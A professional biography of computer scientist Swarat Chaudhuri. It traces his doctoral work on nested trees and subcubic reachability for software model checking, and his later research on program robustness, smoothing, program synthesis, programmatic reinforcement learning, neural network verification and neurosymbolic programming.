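# Swarat Chaudhuri: a professional biography

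## Who is Swarat Chaudhuri, and what did his PhD at Penn achieve?

Swarat Chaudhuri is a computer scientist who works where programming languages, formal methods and machine learning overlap. He is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and, according to UT Austin's *Biography*, a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He went on leave from Austin in fall 2024 to join DeepMind's Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit in London. He has recently worked on AI systems that write programs and mathematical proofs. He trained in an older field that uses logic to verify that ordinary software does what its programmers intended, and his 2007 doctoral thesis is entirely in that field.

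| Period | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur | Bachelor of Technology |
| 2001–2007 | University of Pennsylvania (Penn) | PhD in computer and information science |
| Fall 2007 | NEC Laboratories America | Visiting researcher |
| January 2008–May 2011 | Pennsylvania State University | Assistant professor |
| July 2011–December 2019 | Rice University | Assistant professor; associate professor from July 2015 |
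| From January 2020 | University of Texas at Austin | Associate professor; full professor from September 2023 |
| From fall 2024 | Google DeepMind, London | Research scientist, on leave from Austin |

The dates before 2024 follow Chaudhuri's *Curriculum vitae* (2023).

### What formal methods are

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a program should do and proving that it does so. A specification is a precise account of the behavior required of a program, written in a logic so that a computer can work with it. In formal verification, a computer proves that a program meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody thought to try, a proof covers all of them. In program synthesis, the computer searches for a program that meets a specification, fits a set of examples or scores well on data. Chaudhuri writes in *Swarat Chaudhuri's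 Research Statement* that analyzing programs helps people understand and trust complex systems, and that synthesis makes reliable and efficient programs easier to find. His PhD was about verification, and he worked on synthesis later in his career.

Researchers have tried to prove programs correct since the 1960s. In the tradition of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, a programmer builds the proof by hand, using software that checks the steps. Chaudhuri (2007), in *Logics and Algorithms for Software Model Checking*, calls this a "herculean task" even with modern tools. His thesis uses model checking, which is more automatic. An engineer writes a requirement, such as "after every lock, an unlock eventually follows", in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. A tool then reduces the program to a model that keeps the order in which instructions can run but replaces the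 data with a finite set of facts. The tool searches the model's behavior for a violation of the requirement.

The model permits everything the real program can do and some things it can't. So if the search finds no violation, the program is safe. If it finds one, the tool prints the steps that led to it. The violation may be a false alarm, in which case some tools refine the model and search again. By 2007 chip designers used model checking routinely. Software was harder to check, and one of the bigger successes was Slam, Microsoft's toolkit for verifying device drivers.

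Procedure calls are one reason for the difficulty. Programs consist of procedures that call each other, and sometimes themselves. When a procedure finishes, control returns to the place that called it. The computer keeps track of unfinished calls on a stack, which has no fixed limit. By 2007, model checkers could handle this by using models that include a stack, but engineers still could not write requirements that made full use of these models.

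### The lock rule and nested trees

The thesis opens with a rule about locks, which are markers that a program takes before it touches shared data and gives up afterwards. If a program does not hold the lock when it calls a procedure, it must have released the lock by the time that particular call returns. Any programmer would understand this rule, and many would want it enforced.

To check the rule during a run, a monitor has to store one bit for every unfinished call, recording whether the program held the lock at that point. Ten unfinished calls can produce 1,024 patterns of bits, and recursion allows any number of unfinished calls, so a monitor with a fixed number of states will run out. A finite-state automaton can check anything expressed in the classical temporal logics (LTL, CTL and the more powerful µ-calculus), so none of them can pair a call with its own return when calls nest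 to arbitrary depth.

Giving the specification its own stack, an obvious fix, makes the checking problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Because the program also has a stack, checking it would require deciding whether two languages, each defined using a stack, have any string in common, which is a classic undecidable problem.

Chaudhuri got around this by extending an idea from his adviser, Rajeev Alur, and P. Madhusudan, another computer scientist. A machine with a stack both finds which return matches which call and processes the matched pairs. According to *Nested Words*, a University of Pennsylvania page that Alur maintains, program analysis needs only the processing. So Alur and Madhusudan put the matching into the data. A nested word is a single program run with a link from each call to its return.

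A single run is not enough when a requirement concerns several possible futures at once. Model checkers usually represent those futures as an infinite tree, in which each node is a moment in a run and each branch a possible next step. A nested tree adds "jump-edges" to it, from every call to its matching returns. The definition is strict about how these edges behave:

- A jump-edge always leads forward, and each return has exactly one matching call.
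- Along any one path, a call has at most one matching return.
- Jump-edges on a path never cross, because calls finish in the reverse of the order in which they began.
- If a call never returns along some path, a jump-edge runs from it to a special node marked ∞.

With these edges, the automaton can check the lock rule without unlimited memory, because the tree itself links each call to its matching return. At each call, the automaton sends one bit ("held" or "not held") along the jump-edge. At the matching return, it compares that bit with the lock's current status and rejects if the program now holds a lock it did not hold at the call.

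The thesis introduces a logic, NT-µ, for writing such requirements. Its formulas describe summaries, pieces of a nested tree that run from some point in a procedure to the places where that procedure can exit. A formula about a call has one part for what happens inside the called procedure and another for what must hold at chosen return points. Hoare's preconditions and postconditions can be written directly in this form. The lock rule is an example, with "lock not held" as both the precondition and the postcondition.

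NT-µ can also distinguish what happens in the current call from what happens anywhere later. Chaudhuri's running example is a procedure that writes a value, then either calls itself or pauses, then may read the value several times before it returns. Just before the recursive call, another write can happen only inside the new call, but a read can also happen in the current one. A compiler needs this distinction because a write inside the new call can change global variables but not the caller's local variables. NT-µ can also express security rules, such as one that forbids a sensitive operation if an untrusted procedure has ever run.

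More expressive logics are usually harder to check, but NT-µ has the same worst-case complexity as the µ-calculus and even the far weaker CTL on programs with a stack. Checking any of the three is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time can grow exponentially with the size of the input and no algorithm avoids that in general. *Languages of Nested Trees* (Alur, Chaudhuri and Madhusudan, 2006) proved the matching result for automata and showed that a class of automata on nested trees has exactly the expressive power of NT-µ. That equivalence mirrors a known one between the µ-calculus and ordinary tree automata, and Chaudhuri took it as a sign that the logic was natural rather than ad hoc.

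In 2007 it was less clear how much of this would help a working programmer. Chaudhuri knew of no efficient data structure for storing sets of summaries, which a practical NT-µ checker would need. He did build Pal, a smaller specification language for C programs that uses nested words, on top of an existing model checker called Blast. One trial concerned a reported bug in fcron, a command scheduler for Linux. A procedure in fcron opened a secret file of authorized users and failed to close it, so an attacker could start a malicious program and read the file. Blast could not handle this case because it analyzed library functions poorly, but a few random tests exposed the fault once a Pal rule was inserted into the code. The trials covered only a handful of programs.

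### Reachability in less than cubic time

The second half of the thesis moves from nested trees to a simpler question, whether a run of a program with recursive procedures can get from one given point to another. Many checks reduce to this question, including whether a program can ever reach an error state.

The problem is harder than finding a path in an ordinary graph because a correct analysis must match calls with returns. For example, a main program might call a procedure `bar`, set a global variable `g` to 1, call `bar` again and then read `g`. An analysis that ignores the matching would wrongly report that the program can read `g` before setting it, because it allows a run to enter `bar` from the first call and return to the point after the second, skipping the assignment.

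Every known algorithm collected pairs of points (u, v) such that a run can go from u to v and finish every call it makes on the way. The algorithms started with pairs joined by a single step, then combined pairs that met end to end. When a pair joined a procedure's entry to its exit, they added a new pair at each place that called the procedure. With n points there are up to n² pairs, and finding others to combine with each one takes about n steps, so the total is about n³ steps, and doubling the size of the program multiplies the time by eight. Researchers had come to think this "cubic bottleneck" was inherent in the problem.

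Chaudhuri found a faster algorithm. The known pairs can be written as a table of zeros and ones, where each point has a row marking the points it reaches. To process a pair (u, v), the algorithm compares two rows to find the points that v reaches and u does not yet reach. Chaudhuri cut the rows into blocks of about ½ log n bits. There are so few possible blocks that the computer can work out the answers for all of them beforehand and look them up. Comparing two rows then takes about n/log n steps instead of n, so the total over all the pairs is n³/log n.

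The trick came from Wojciech Rytter, who had used it in the 1980s on a different problem about machines with stacks, and the thesis abstract calls the result "a simple adaptation of a known technique". Adapting it still took an argument. In Rytter's setting, one known pair leads to only a fixed number of new pairs through matching stack operations, but here it can lead to one for every place that calls a procedure, which looks like enough extra work to make the running time cubic again. Chaudhuri instead bounded the total number of these steps over the whole run. Each step adds a pair to the table, and no pair is added twice, so there are at most n² steps.

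He then asked whether programs with less recursion are easier. The bounds below, from chapter 6, are for reachability between all pairs of n points. O(...) gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

| Recursion in the program | Time |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | O(n³/log n) |
| Allowed, but the stack stays bounded | O(n³/log² n) |
| None | O(n^2.376), the time for multiplying two n × n Boolean matrices |

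The result in the middle row required the most new work, and Chaudhuri considered its algorithm his main new one. If a program has no infinite recursion, an analysis can finish with a called procedure before it needs the answer at the call. A single depth-first search can therefore do the whole analysis, provided it can handle edges added during the search. No existing subcubic method for finding all the paths in a graph could do that, so he devised one.

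The achievement is theoretical. It showed that people were slightly wrong about a speed limit they had used to explain why their tools were slow, but it doesn't make program analysis dramatically faster. For a program with a million points, log n is about 20, and constant factors can cancel out a gain of that size. Chaudhuri wrote that the older cubic method would beat his algorithm for the non-recursive case in any reasonable application, and he left practical trials of his other two algorithms to later work.

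Chaudhuri left open whether the general problem is as easy as matrix multiplication, which would bring the exponent below three. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) restates a reason for doubt: under standard conjectures, a combinatorial algorithm with a lower exponent for certain versions of the problem would also mean a breakthrough in matrix multiplication. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) cites a new algorithm that beats his general bound. It runs in O(n³(log log n)²/(log n)²), which improves the logarithmic factors but leaves the exponent at three.

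### Mentors, summers and prizes

In the acknowledgements, Chaudhuri credits Alur with an "enormous" imprint on how he identifies, formulates and solves problems. He praises Alur's ability to find clean formulations and the central point, and thanks him for giving a student plenty of freedom. The publication record supports this account, since Alur co-wrote each of the first seven papers on Chaudhuri's list. Madhusudan shared in much of the thesis work and co-wrote the two 2006 papers behind the theory of nested trees. Chaudhuri wrote the Pal paper with Alur, and wrote the 2008 paper on subcubic algorithms alone.

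He spent three summers in industrial research, at Bell Labs in 2002, the software-analysis company GrammaTech in 2005 and IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in 2006. The first two are closely connected to his work on reachability. Kousha Etessami, his mentor at Bell Labs, had helped define the recursive program models that Chaudhuri analyzed. David Melski, his mentor at GrammaTech, had worked with Thomas Reps to describe a standard cubic-time algorithm that Chaudhuri's thesis speeds up.

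The dissertation won two awards in 2007. Penn gave it the Morris and Dorothy Rubinoff Award, which recognizes a dissertation that has led, or could lead, to innovative applications of computer technology. SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave it its outstanding dissertation award, now named after the computer scientist John C. Reynolds. The citation in SIGPLAN's *John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award* commends nested trees for supporting modular statements of correctness and the work for its "great potential for long-term utility." It also describes the fast algorithm as one for nested trees, which conflates the two halves of the thesis.

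The prediction has held up unevenly. Researchers were still working on the reachability problem in 2026, but nested trees have drawn less follow-up research. Alur's list of such research has dozens of entries on nested words and only four under nested trees, two of them by Chaudhuri, Alur and Madhusudan themselves and none later than 2008, though the list may well be incomplete. Chaudhuri returned to the thesis as a guest on Sean Welleck's podcast, The Thesis Review, while he was an associate professor at Austin. The episode, *43 Swarat Chaudhuri Logics and Algorithms for Software Model Checking*, starts with reasoning about programs and goes on to safer machine learning and the future of program synthesis.

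## How did he move from programming languages to machine learning at Penn State and Rice?

Chaudhuri's thesis used logic to reason about programs. After joining Penn State in 2008, he also began to treat programs as functions with slopes, jumps and flat stretches, which can be studied with calculus. This work involved little machine learning at first. But neural networks are trained by following slopes, and by 2018 he was combining them with code.

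### Proving that small errors stay small

Many programs run on inputs that are slightly wrong, such as readings from an unreliable sensor. An ordinary proof of correctness covers each exact input, but a tiny error in the input could still change the output completely. Chaudhuri worked on ruling this out with Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research and Roberto Lublinerman, his PhD student at Penn State. Their *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010) gave a method for proving that a program is continuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the input cause only arbitrarily small changes to the output. *Proving Programs Robust* (2011), which they wrote with Sara Navidpour, added a stricter condition. If the input changes by at most ε, the output may change by at most Kε, where K can depend on the size of the input but not on its values. The function eˣ is continuous but fails this condition,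 because it amplifies errors more and more as x grows.

Branches are the main obstacle because in a program of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B", the smallest error can send the computer down the other branch. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) pointed out that many everyday programs are continuous despite their branches, which computer scientists had long taken to mean that software is discontinuous by nature. If every number in a list changes by at most 1, every entry of the sorted list also changes by at most 1, whatever branches the sorting program takes. Similarly, small changes in road lengths change the length of the shortest route on a map only a little, though the route itself can change abruptly.

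Their proof method checks the inputs where a small error can change which branch runs. For example, a program might replace x with x/2 if x is above 2, and with 11 − 5x otherwise. Each branch is continuous, and a small error can change the choice only near x = 2. Both branches give 1 at x = 2, so the whole program is continuous. The slopes are ½ and −5, so K is 5.

Loops are harder to analyze. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited place, and when several places tie, a tiny change in the map can reorder the steps. The method treats the tied steps as one group because their order doesn't affect the result once the whole group is done. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, nobody had previously been able to reason automatically about continuity in programs with loops.

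The researchers tried their tool on 13 continuous algorithms. It proved 11 of them continuous, failing on Quick Sort and one other, and found the best possible K for nine of the 11. A person sometimes had to specify the groups of steps or supply a fact that holds on every pass through a loop. The analysis also assumed infinitely precise numbers, which real computers don't have.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded this work through a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, which Chaudhuri won in 2010 while at Penn State. The award provided $426,457 over five years. The 2011 paper won a distinguished paper award at ESEC/FSE, a software-engineering conference. By then he had moved to Rice University.

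### Giving a program a slope

Some programs do jump, and these are hard to tune. A thermostat program, for instance, needs two settings, the temperatures at which it turns the heater on and off. To choose them, an engineer can write a second program that simulates the room and returns an error, the distance between the simulated temperatures and the desired ones. A numerical search then tries nearby settings and moves towards lower error, but it gets stuck wherever the error is flat.

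In *Smooth Interpretation* (2010), Chaudhuri and Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT proposed searching on a smooth approximation of the program instead. The approximation adds random noise from a bell curve to the input and returns the average output. Solar-Lezama became a frequent collaborator.

For example, suppose a program returns 0 if x is below 5 and 10 otherwise. A search for a lower output that starts at x = 7 finds the same value on either side and has no reason to move. If the noise has width β (its standard deviation), the smoothed output is

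10 × Φ((x − 5)/β),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With β = 1 and x = 4, the noise carries x past 5 about 16% of the time, so the average output is about 1.6.

| x | Original output | Smoothed output, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 10 | 9.8 |

Now the search can go downhill from 7. A narrower bell curve stays closer to the original program but brings back the flat stretches. The algorithm therefore starts with a wide curve and narrows it as the search proceeds.

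For a realistic program, nobody can compute this average exactly, and random samples may miss the runs that matter most. Smooth interpretation runs the program on a bell curve of inputs, splits the curve into weighted pieces at each branch, and merges pieces when there are too many.

One test used a controller that turns a wheel to a target angle and can apply a brake. Its error was 0 if the wheel ended within 0.00001 radians of the target and 10 otherwise, almost as in the toy example above. The ordinary search found settings that left the wheel drifting with the brake on the whole time, while the smoothed search found settings that brought it to the target. Another test involved finding the speeds at which a car should change gear. From two of three starting points, only the smoothed search escaped the flat regions. From the third, the ordinary search did better, because smoothing can move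 the lowest point. Those runs kept β fixed, and narrowing it is meant to correct this shift.

Smoothing turns a sudden step into a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama noted that neural networks already used sigmoids in place of hard thresholds because they make learning more efficient. Unlike the usual methods for training networks, their search method, Nelder-Mead, compares outputs at several points and never calculates a slope. In *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023) later combined smooth interpretation with automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute these slopes, or gradients, in machine learning.

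In *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (2014), Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama looked for settings that scored well and also met a formal specification, because settings that score well can still be unsafe. Chaudhuri later drew on this method for his work on verified learning at UT Austin.

### Writing programs from examples

At Rice, Chaudhuri worked more on program synthesis. With the roboticist Lydia Kavraki, he generated robot plans from formal requirements, which meant reasoning about the robot's high-level task and its physical movements together. With John Feser, then an undergraduate, and Isil Dillig of UT Austin, he built λ2, a tool that writes a program from a few examples of its input and output.

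Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig, in *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples* (2015), combined search with logical deduction. Their system, λ2, first proposes program outlines with holes, such as "apply some unknown function to every item in the list", and considers only those whose data types fit the examples. It then uses deduction to eliminate outlines that cannot work. If the input [1, 1] must become [2, 3], applying one function to each item cannot work, since the function would have to turn 1 into both 2 and 3. Deduction also breaks a problem into smaller ones. If [1, 2] must become [3, 4], the missing function must turn 1 into 3 and 2 into 4. λ2 tries simpler candidates first, and any answer it returns is the simplest program in its language that fits the examples, which discourages programs that merely memorize them.

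λ2 took 115 seconds to write a program from four examples that drops each student's lowest score from a list of score lists. It took 84 seconds to find a program from four other examples that combines lists in every possible way. David Barron and Christopher Strachey had published exactly the same program decades earlier, and two later computer scientists called it "arrestingly beautiful". Most of the more than 40 test problems took only a few seconds.

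λ2 did not learn from other people's code. It began each problem with the same rules and the same measure of simplicity.

### When and why he turned to learning

Chaudhuri gained access to such code through a larger project, Pliny, which ran from 2014 to 2018 and tried to analyze and write software using very large code collections. The US defense research agency DARPA funded it with about $11 million through a program called MUSE, and Chaudhuri oversaw $2 million of that. He led the part on verification, repair and synthesis. The team included Rice colleagues such as Chris Jermaine, along with researchers from UT Austin, the University of Wisconsin and GrammaTech, where Chaudhuri had been an intern. In 2015 he also won a $50,000 Google Research Award for "statistical program synthesis", aimed at helping programmers use software libraries.

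Judging by his publication list, the clearest date for the move is 2018, when he published his first papers at all three of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. ML Anthology's *Chaudhuri, Swarat* lists nothing earlier. But he had already used learning in his research. A 2008 paper on finding the conditions under which programs behave correctly has "tree learning" in its title, and a 2014 paper with Jermaine and others was about learning to grade student programs in a massive online course. In 2017 he, Jermaine and Vijayaraghavan Murali, a postdoctoral researcher, used learned models of normal program behavior to flag code that was probably buggy.

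The talks on Chaudhuri's CV show the change happening a little before 2018:

| Date | Title of talk |
|---|---|
| Fall 2011 | Composing Composure: Reasoning about Robustness of Programs |
| Spring 2014 | Adventures in Automated Programming |
| November 2016 | Guiding Formal Methods with Discovered Knowledge |
| Spring 2017 | Learning to Write Code, Automatically |
| Summer 2019 | Machine Learning as Program Synthesis |

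In the research statement he later wrote at Austin, Chaudhuri named two obstacles to formal methods that he believed learning could remove. One is the need for detailed specifications, which few programmers want to write. A system that has learned from existing code can work from a vague or incomplete request. The other is the computation needed to search through enormous numbers of possible programs and proofs. A learned model can direct that search towards promising candidates. He also thought formal methods should help machine learning, because they might ease neural networks' problems with trust, safety and efficiency.

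### Bayou: a network for the outline, a search for the details

Bayou, the system that Chaudhuri presented at ICLR in 2018, works from a vague request. Murali, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation*, built it to write the body of a Java method from a few hints, such as the name of a library function or a data type that the code should use. It works in four steps:

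1. Before training, software reduces each method in a large code collection to a sketch. The sketch keeps the loops, branches, library calls and data types but drops variable names and constants.
2. A neural network learns which sketches go with which hints.
3. Given new hints, the network proposes several likely sketches.
4. A symbolic search fills in each sketch one piece at a time, using only variables of the right type. If it reaches a dead end, it starts again.

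Given only the hint `readLine`, Bayou could write code that opened a file, read it line by line, handled errors and closed the file. Sometimes the code read from a different source, but adding the hint `FileReader` usually fixed that.

The network predicts the overall shape of the program, which is hard to guess with symbolic tools, while the search enforces the language's strict rules, which are hard for a network to learn. The finished code is type-safe, meaning that it never uses one kind of data where the language requires another, but it can still do the wrong thing.

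The researchers took 150,000 methods from about 1,500 Android apps and translated them into a simplified version of Java. They set aside 10,000 for testing and counted how often Bayou's top ten suggestions included the original program, ignoring variable names. With all the hints, they included it for 59% of the test programs, compared with 13% for a similar network trained on full code instead of sketches. With only a quarter of the hints, the figures were 21% and 2%.

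The comparison is good evidence for sketches, but the test was easier than real use. The software extracted the hints from the programs that Bayou had to reproduce. Nearly half of the test cases also used a combination of hints and sketch that had appeared in training. With half the hints, Bayou scored 44% on the full test set but 23% on the new combinations.

Other researchers took up the idea, and *Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (2019) cites Bayou's approach as an inspiration. Chaudhuri contrasts Bayou with later, purely neural systems such as OpenAI's Codex, which generate code without enforcing type safety.

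### Driving a car with readable code

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. The system learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, which people can't easily read or verify. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chaudhuri's PhD student Abhinav Verma, with Murali and colleagues, wanted the policy to be a short program instead.

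The researchers ran their main test in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They first limited the programs to sets of if-then rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects an error based on its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The computer then had to find the rules and the numbers.

Searching directly for a high-reward program worked badly, because a small edit to a program can ruin the whole lap. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to drive first and then searched for a program that imitated it. An imitator soon gets into situations the network never met, such as heading for a wall, so after each round of search the researchers had the program drive a lap and recorded what the network would have done at every point. They added these records to the examples for the program to imitate and searched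 again, until the reward stopped improving.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with two of the 29 available sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

| Test | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time on the easier track | 54 seconds | 1 minute 2 seconds |
| Lap time on the harder track | 1 minute 50 seconds | 2 minutes 39 seconds |
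| Distance before crashing on the easier track, with two key sensors failing half the time | 21 meters | 1,976 meters |
| New tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program was slower but much sturdier, and it steered more smoothly. The researchers could also prove facts about its behavior, such as that the acceleration command cannot change by more than a fixed amount if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings. They knew of no tool that could verify their neural network in a reasonable time.

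Much of this sturdiness probably came from the controllers that people had supplied. A version with no if-then rules was only 0.04 seconds per lap slower on the easier track and about six seconds slower on the harder one. The neural network had to learn to drive without those controllers, and the researchers compared the program with only one kind of network. Imitation still mattered. Without the network to copy, the search found a program that took over two minutes per lap on the easier track, and it found none within twelve hours on the harder one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, judged that the method performed satisfactorily, though worse than neural policies, and that its policies were easier to interpret.

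Copying a finished network has a built-in weakness, because the best short program may not resemble the network at all. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called Propel, which they developed with Yisong Yue of Caltech. Propel goes back and forth between code and network:

1. Start with a program and add a neural network, so that the action is the sum of their outputs.
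2. Keep the program fixed and train the network to improve the combined policy.
3. Distill the combination into a new program by imitation.
4. Repeat from the new program.

Each round therefore starts from behavior that readable code can already produce. Verma and colleagues also proved that the programs' average cost over T rounds exceeds that of the best possible program by at most on the order of σ√(1/T + ε) + b, where σ measures the noise in training, ε the error in distillation and b any systematic error in the training signal. More rounds reduce the 1/T term, and the other errors do not accumulate over rounds. The proof assumes that the cost is convex, which roughly means that it has no low points other than the lowest one. Real driving problems may not satisfy this assumption. In experiments on three control problems, including TORCS, Propel could significantly outperform earlier methods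 for learning such programs.

### Robustness again, now for neural networks

Chaudhuri also returned to robustness. From June to December 2017 he was a visiting professor at ETH Zürich, where he worked with Martin Vechev's group on AI2, a tool for verifying neural networks. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) aimed to prove that every input close to a given one, such as slightly altered versions of a photograph, gets the same label. The tool passes a whole region of inputs through the network, using a shape that covers every possible result and perhaps some impossible ones. If the entire shape gets the same label, the proof is complete. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which Chaudhuri wrote with Greg Anderson, Shankara Pailoor and Isil Dillig, combined this kind of proof with a numerical search for counterexamples. Their tool, Charon, significantly outperformed AI2 and two other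 verifiers on hundreds of test problems, and the paper won a distinguished paper award at PLDI, a leading programming-languages conference.

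## What has he built at UT Austin, and what has he argued in public?

Chaudhuri moved to UT Austin in January 2020 and became a full professor in September 2023. At Rice he had worked on neural networks that write programs, policies written in readable code, and tools that verify neural networks. At Austin he combined these lines of work so that a system could learn from data and a computer could still prove properties of the result. Later he also worked on mathematical proofs, using large language models to suggest the steps.

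### The Trishul lab

Chaudhuri directs Trishul, a lab whose stated goal is intelligent systems that excel at reasoning and are "reliable, secure, and transparent by construction". "By construction" means the guarantees come from a system's design, not from testing and patching it afterwards.

In September 2023 Chaudhuri listed 12 current PhD students on his CV. Two of them, Amitayush Thakur and George Tsoukalas, worked on theorem proving. Others worked on verified machine learning, language models for code, and learning rules from images and other perceptual data. Two former PhD students became professors, Abhinav Verma at Penn State and Greg Anderson at Reed College, as did Anders Miltner, a former postdoctoral researcher, at Simon Fraser University. Two other former PhD students, Chenxi Yang and Yeming Wen, went to Meta.

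Isil Dillig, his co-author on λ2, became a colleague at Austin and co-advised Anderson and Miltner. In 2022 she, Chaudhuri, Miltner and two students won a distinguished paper award at POPL, a leading programming-languages conference, for a new way to write recursive programs automatically. Bottom-up synthesis builds small pieces of code, runs them on examples and combines the useful ones. This is awkward for recursive programs, because a piece that calls the whole program cannot run until that program exists. Their method first assumes that each recursive call returns whatever value would make the examples work. If the finished program contradicts those assumptions, the method adds this information to the specification and tries again.

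With Chris Jermaine of Rice and Thomas Reps of Wisconsin, Chaudhuri continued the work begun with Bayou. Their 2021 system lets a neural network query a program analyzer as it writes code, for example to find out which variables are available at that point. Chaudhuri reports that it made fewer semantic errors on long pieces of code than the transformers of the time, and that he was helping a team at Google X use some of these ideas in a product. With Greg Durrett, a specialist in natural language, he built systems that search for a chain of reasoning steps, each drawing a conclusion from statements in ordinary English, much as a theorem prover does with formulas.

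Many of these partners also belonged to "Understanding the World with Code", a National Science Foundation Expedition that ran from 2020 to 2025. Its members included Chaudhuri, Dillig, Jermaine, Yisong Yue of Caltech, and a large MIT group with Armando Solar-Lezama, the biologist Phillip Sharp and the machine-learning researcher Regina Barzilay. Chaudhuri's share of the funding was $616,610. The project applied program synthesis to science, where researchers want models that are readable as well as accurate. Yue was also the senior program chair of ICLR 2024, and Chaudhuri was one of the program chairs. Chaudhuri had presented Bayou at an earlier meeting of this machine-learning conference.

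### Neurosymbolic programming

A neurosymbolic program combines neural networks with ordinary, human-readable code. Chaudhuri, Yue, Solar-Lezama and three other researchers surveyed the field in *Neurosymbolic Programming* (2021), which treats learning as a kind of program synthesis. A person first chooses a small programming language suited to the task. The computer then searches that language for a program that scores well on data and, in some versions, also meets a formal specification. The computer has to find both the program's structure and the numbers inside it.

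One argument for this approach is that it needs less data. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a 2025 handbook chapter, Chaudhuri points out that a program with a loop handles a list of any length, whereas a neural network often fails to generalize from a modest number of examples. The choice of programming language also lets experts supply knowledge, such as the standard control formulas in Propel's driving programs.

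The other argument is that people can read the result. Chaudhuri's main example is Near, a method from 2020 that he developed with Yue's group and used to label the behavior of laboratory mice. It looks for a program that minimizes

s(α) + ζ(α, θ),

where α is the program's structure, θ the numbers in it, s a penalty for complexity and ζ the share of wrong predictions.

Near builds programs from the top down, so most of the candidates it considers still have holes in them. To judge an unfinished program u, it puts small neural networks in the holes, trains them and measures the remaining error, h(u). A sufficiently flexible network can imitate any code that might go into a hole. The best network should therefore do at least as well as the best code, apart from some training error ε. If J(u) is the lowest cost that finishing the program would really add, then

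h(u) ≤ J(u) + ε.

The estimate is thus almost never too pessimistic, and A*, a standard search method, can use it to postpone poor candidates without losing the best one. The program A* returns is at most ε worse than the best possible program, though in practice nobody knows exactly how large ε is.

One program found this way detects when one mouse is sniffing another. In plain English, it labels the action a sniff if the mice are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, which is a small loss in accuracy for a model that a biologist can question. But the English version leaves out the program's nine fitted numbers, so the program is less transparent than that description suggests.

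### Revel: proving safety during training

Reinforcement learning poses a particular safety problem because the system learns by trial and error, so a robot may crash long before it has a finished policy to verify. A verifier could check the policy after every update, but verifying a neural network is slow and training involves many updates.

Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri addressed this in 2020 with Revel. In each Revel policy, a neural network proposes an action, a short symbolic check tests it, and a simple backup controller takes over if the action fails. Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. The check allows an action that would leave the cart 11 meters from the wall at that speed, but if the action would leave only 9 meters, the backup controller brakes instead.

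The proof holds whatever the network has learned. If the cart can still stop in time, it will still be able to after braking or after any action that passes the check, so it never hits the wall. Chaudhuri explains that the verifier replaces the network with an arbitrary choice and proves that the remaining symbolic program is safe for every choice.

A cautious backup controller would keep interrupting a network that had learned a better way to drive. Revel therefore improves both the controller and the network by going back and forth between the two, as Propel does. It also keeps the safety check in place while the network trains, and the verifier must prove every symbolic controller safe, including the first.

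In the experiments, Revel kept exploration safe in many settings where Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method that tries to limit unsafe behavior without proving each action safe, did not. It also found better-performing policies than earlier methods with verified exploration did. But the guarantee depends on Revel's model of the world, so the proof no longer applies if the cart's brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

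Revel works because its symbolic parts can override the network, but in many programs ordinary code acts on whatever the network outputs. In 2022, Yang and Chaudhuri developed a training method for such programs. It samples paths through the program, calculates how far each is from being provably safe, and estimates which changes to the network would reduce that distance. Training can then improve safety gradually, an idea Chaudhuri took from his 2014 work on smoothed proof search. Meta gave him a $55,000 research award in 2022 for this kind of work on verified learning.

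### Have large models made this unnecessary?

Large general-purpose models have since overtaken specialized hybrids at many tasks, including Bayou's own task of writing code from a vague request. Nobody had to design a small language for them or list the rules of Java. Neurosymbolic programming relies on human knowledge by design, and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that rely on human knowledge lose in the long run to methods that exploit more computing power.

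Mathematics offers some support for this objection. In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) note that specialized systems need less data and computing power but rarely transfer to other problems without substantial changes. AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine, reached the level of an olympiad medalist, but its engine handles only geometry. Ju and Dong add that general models may still do worse than specialized ones on narrow problems.

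Chaudhuri concedes in the handbook chapter that searching through possible programs is slow and that a badly chosen language can exclude the right answer. He says the approach is applicable in principle but not yet in practice to some tasks, such as answering complex questions about ordinary text or finding readable policies for robots in the real world.

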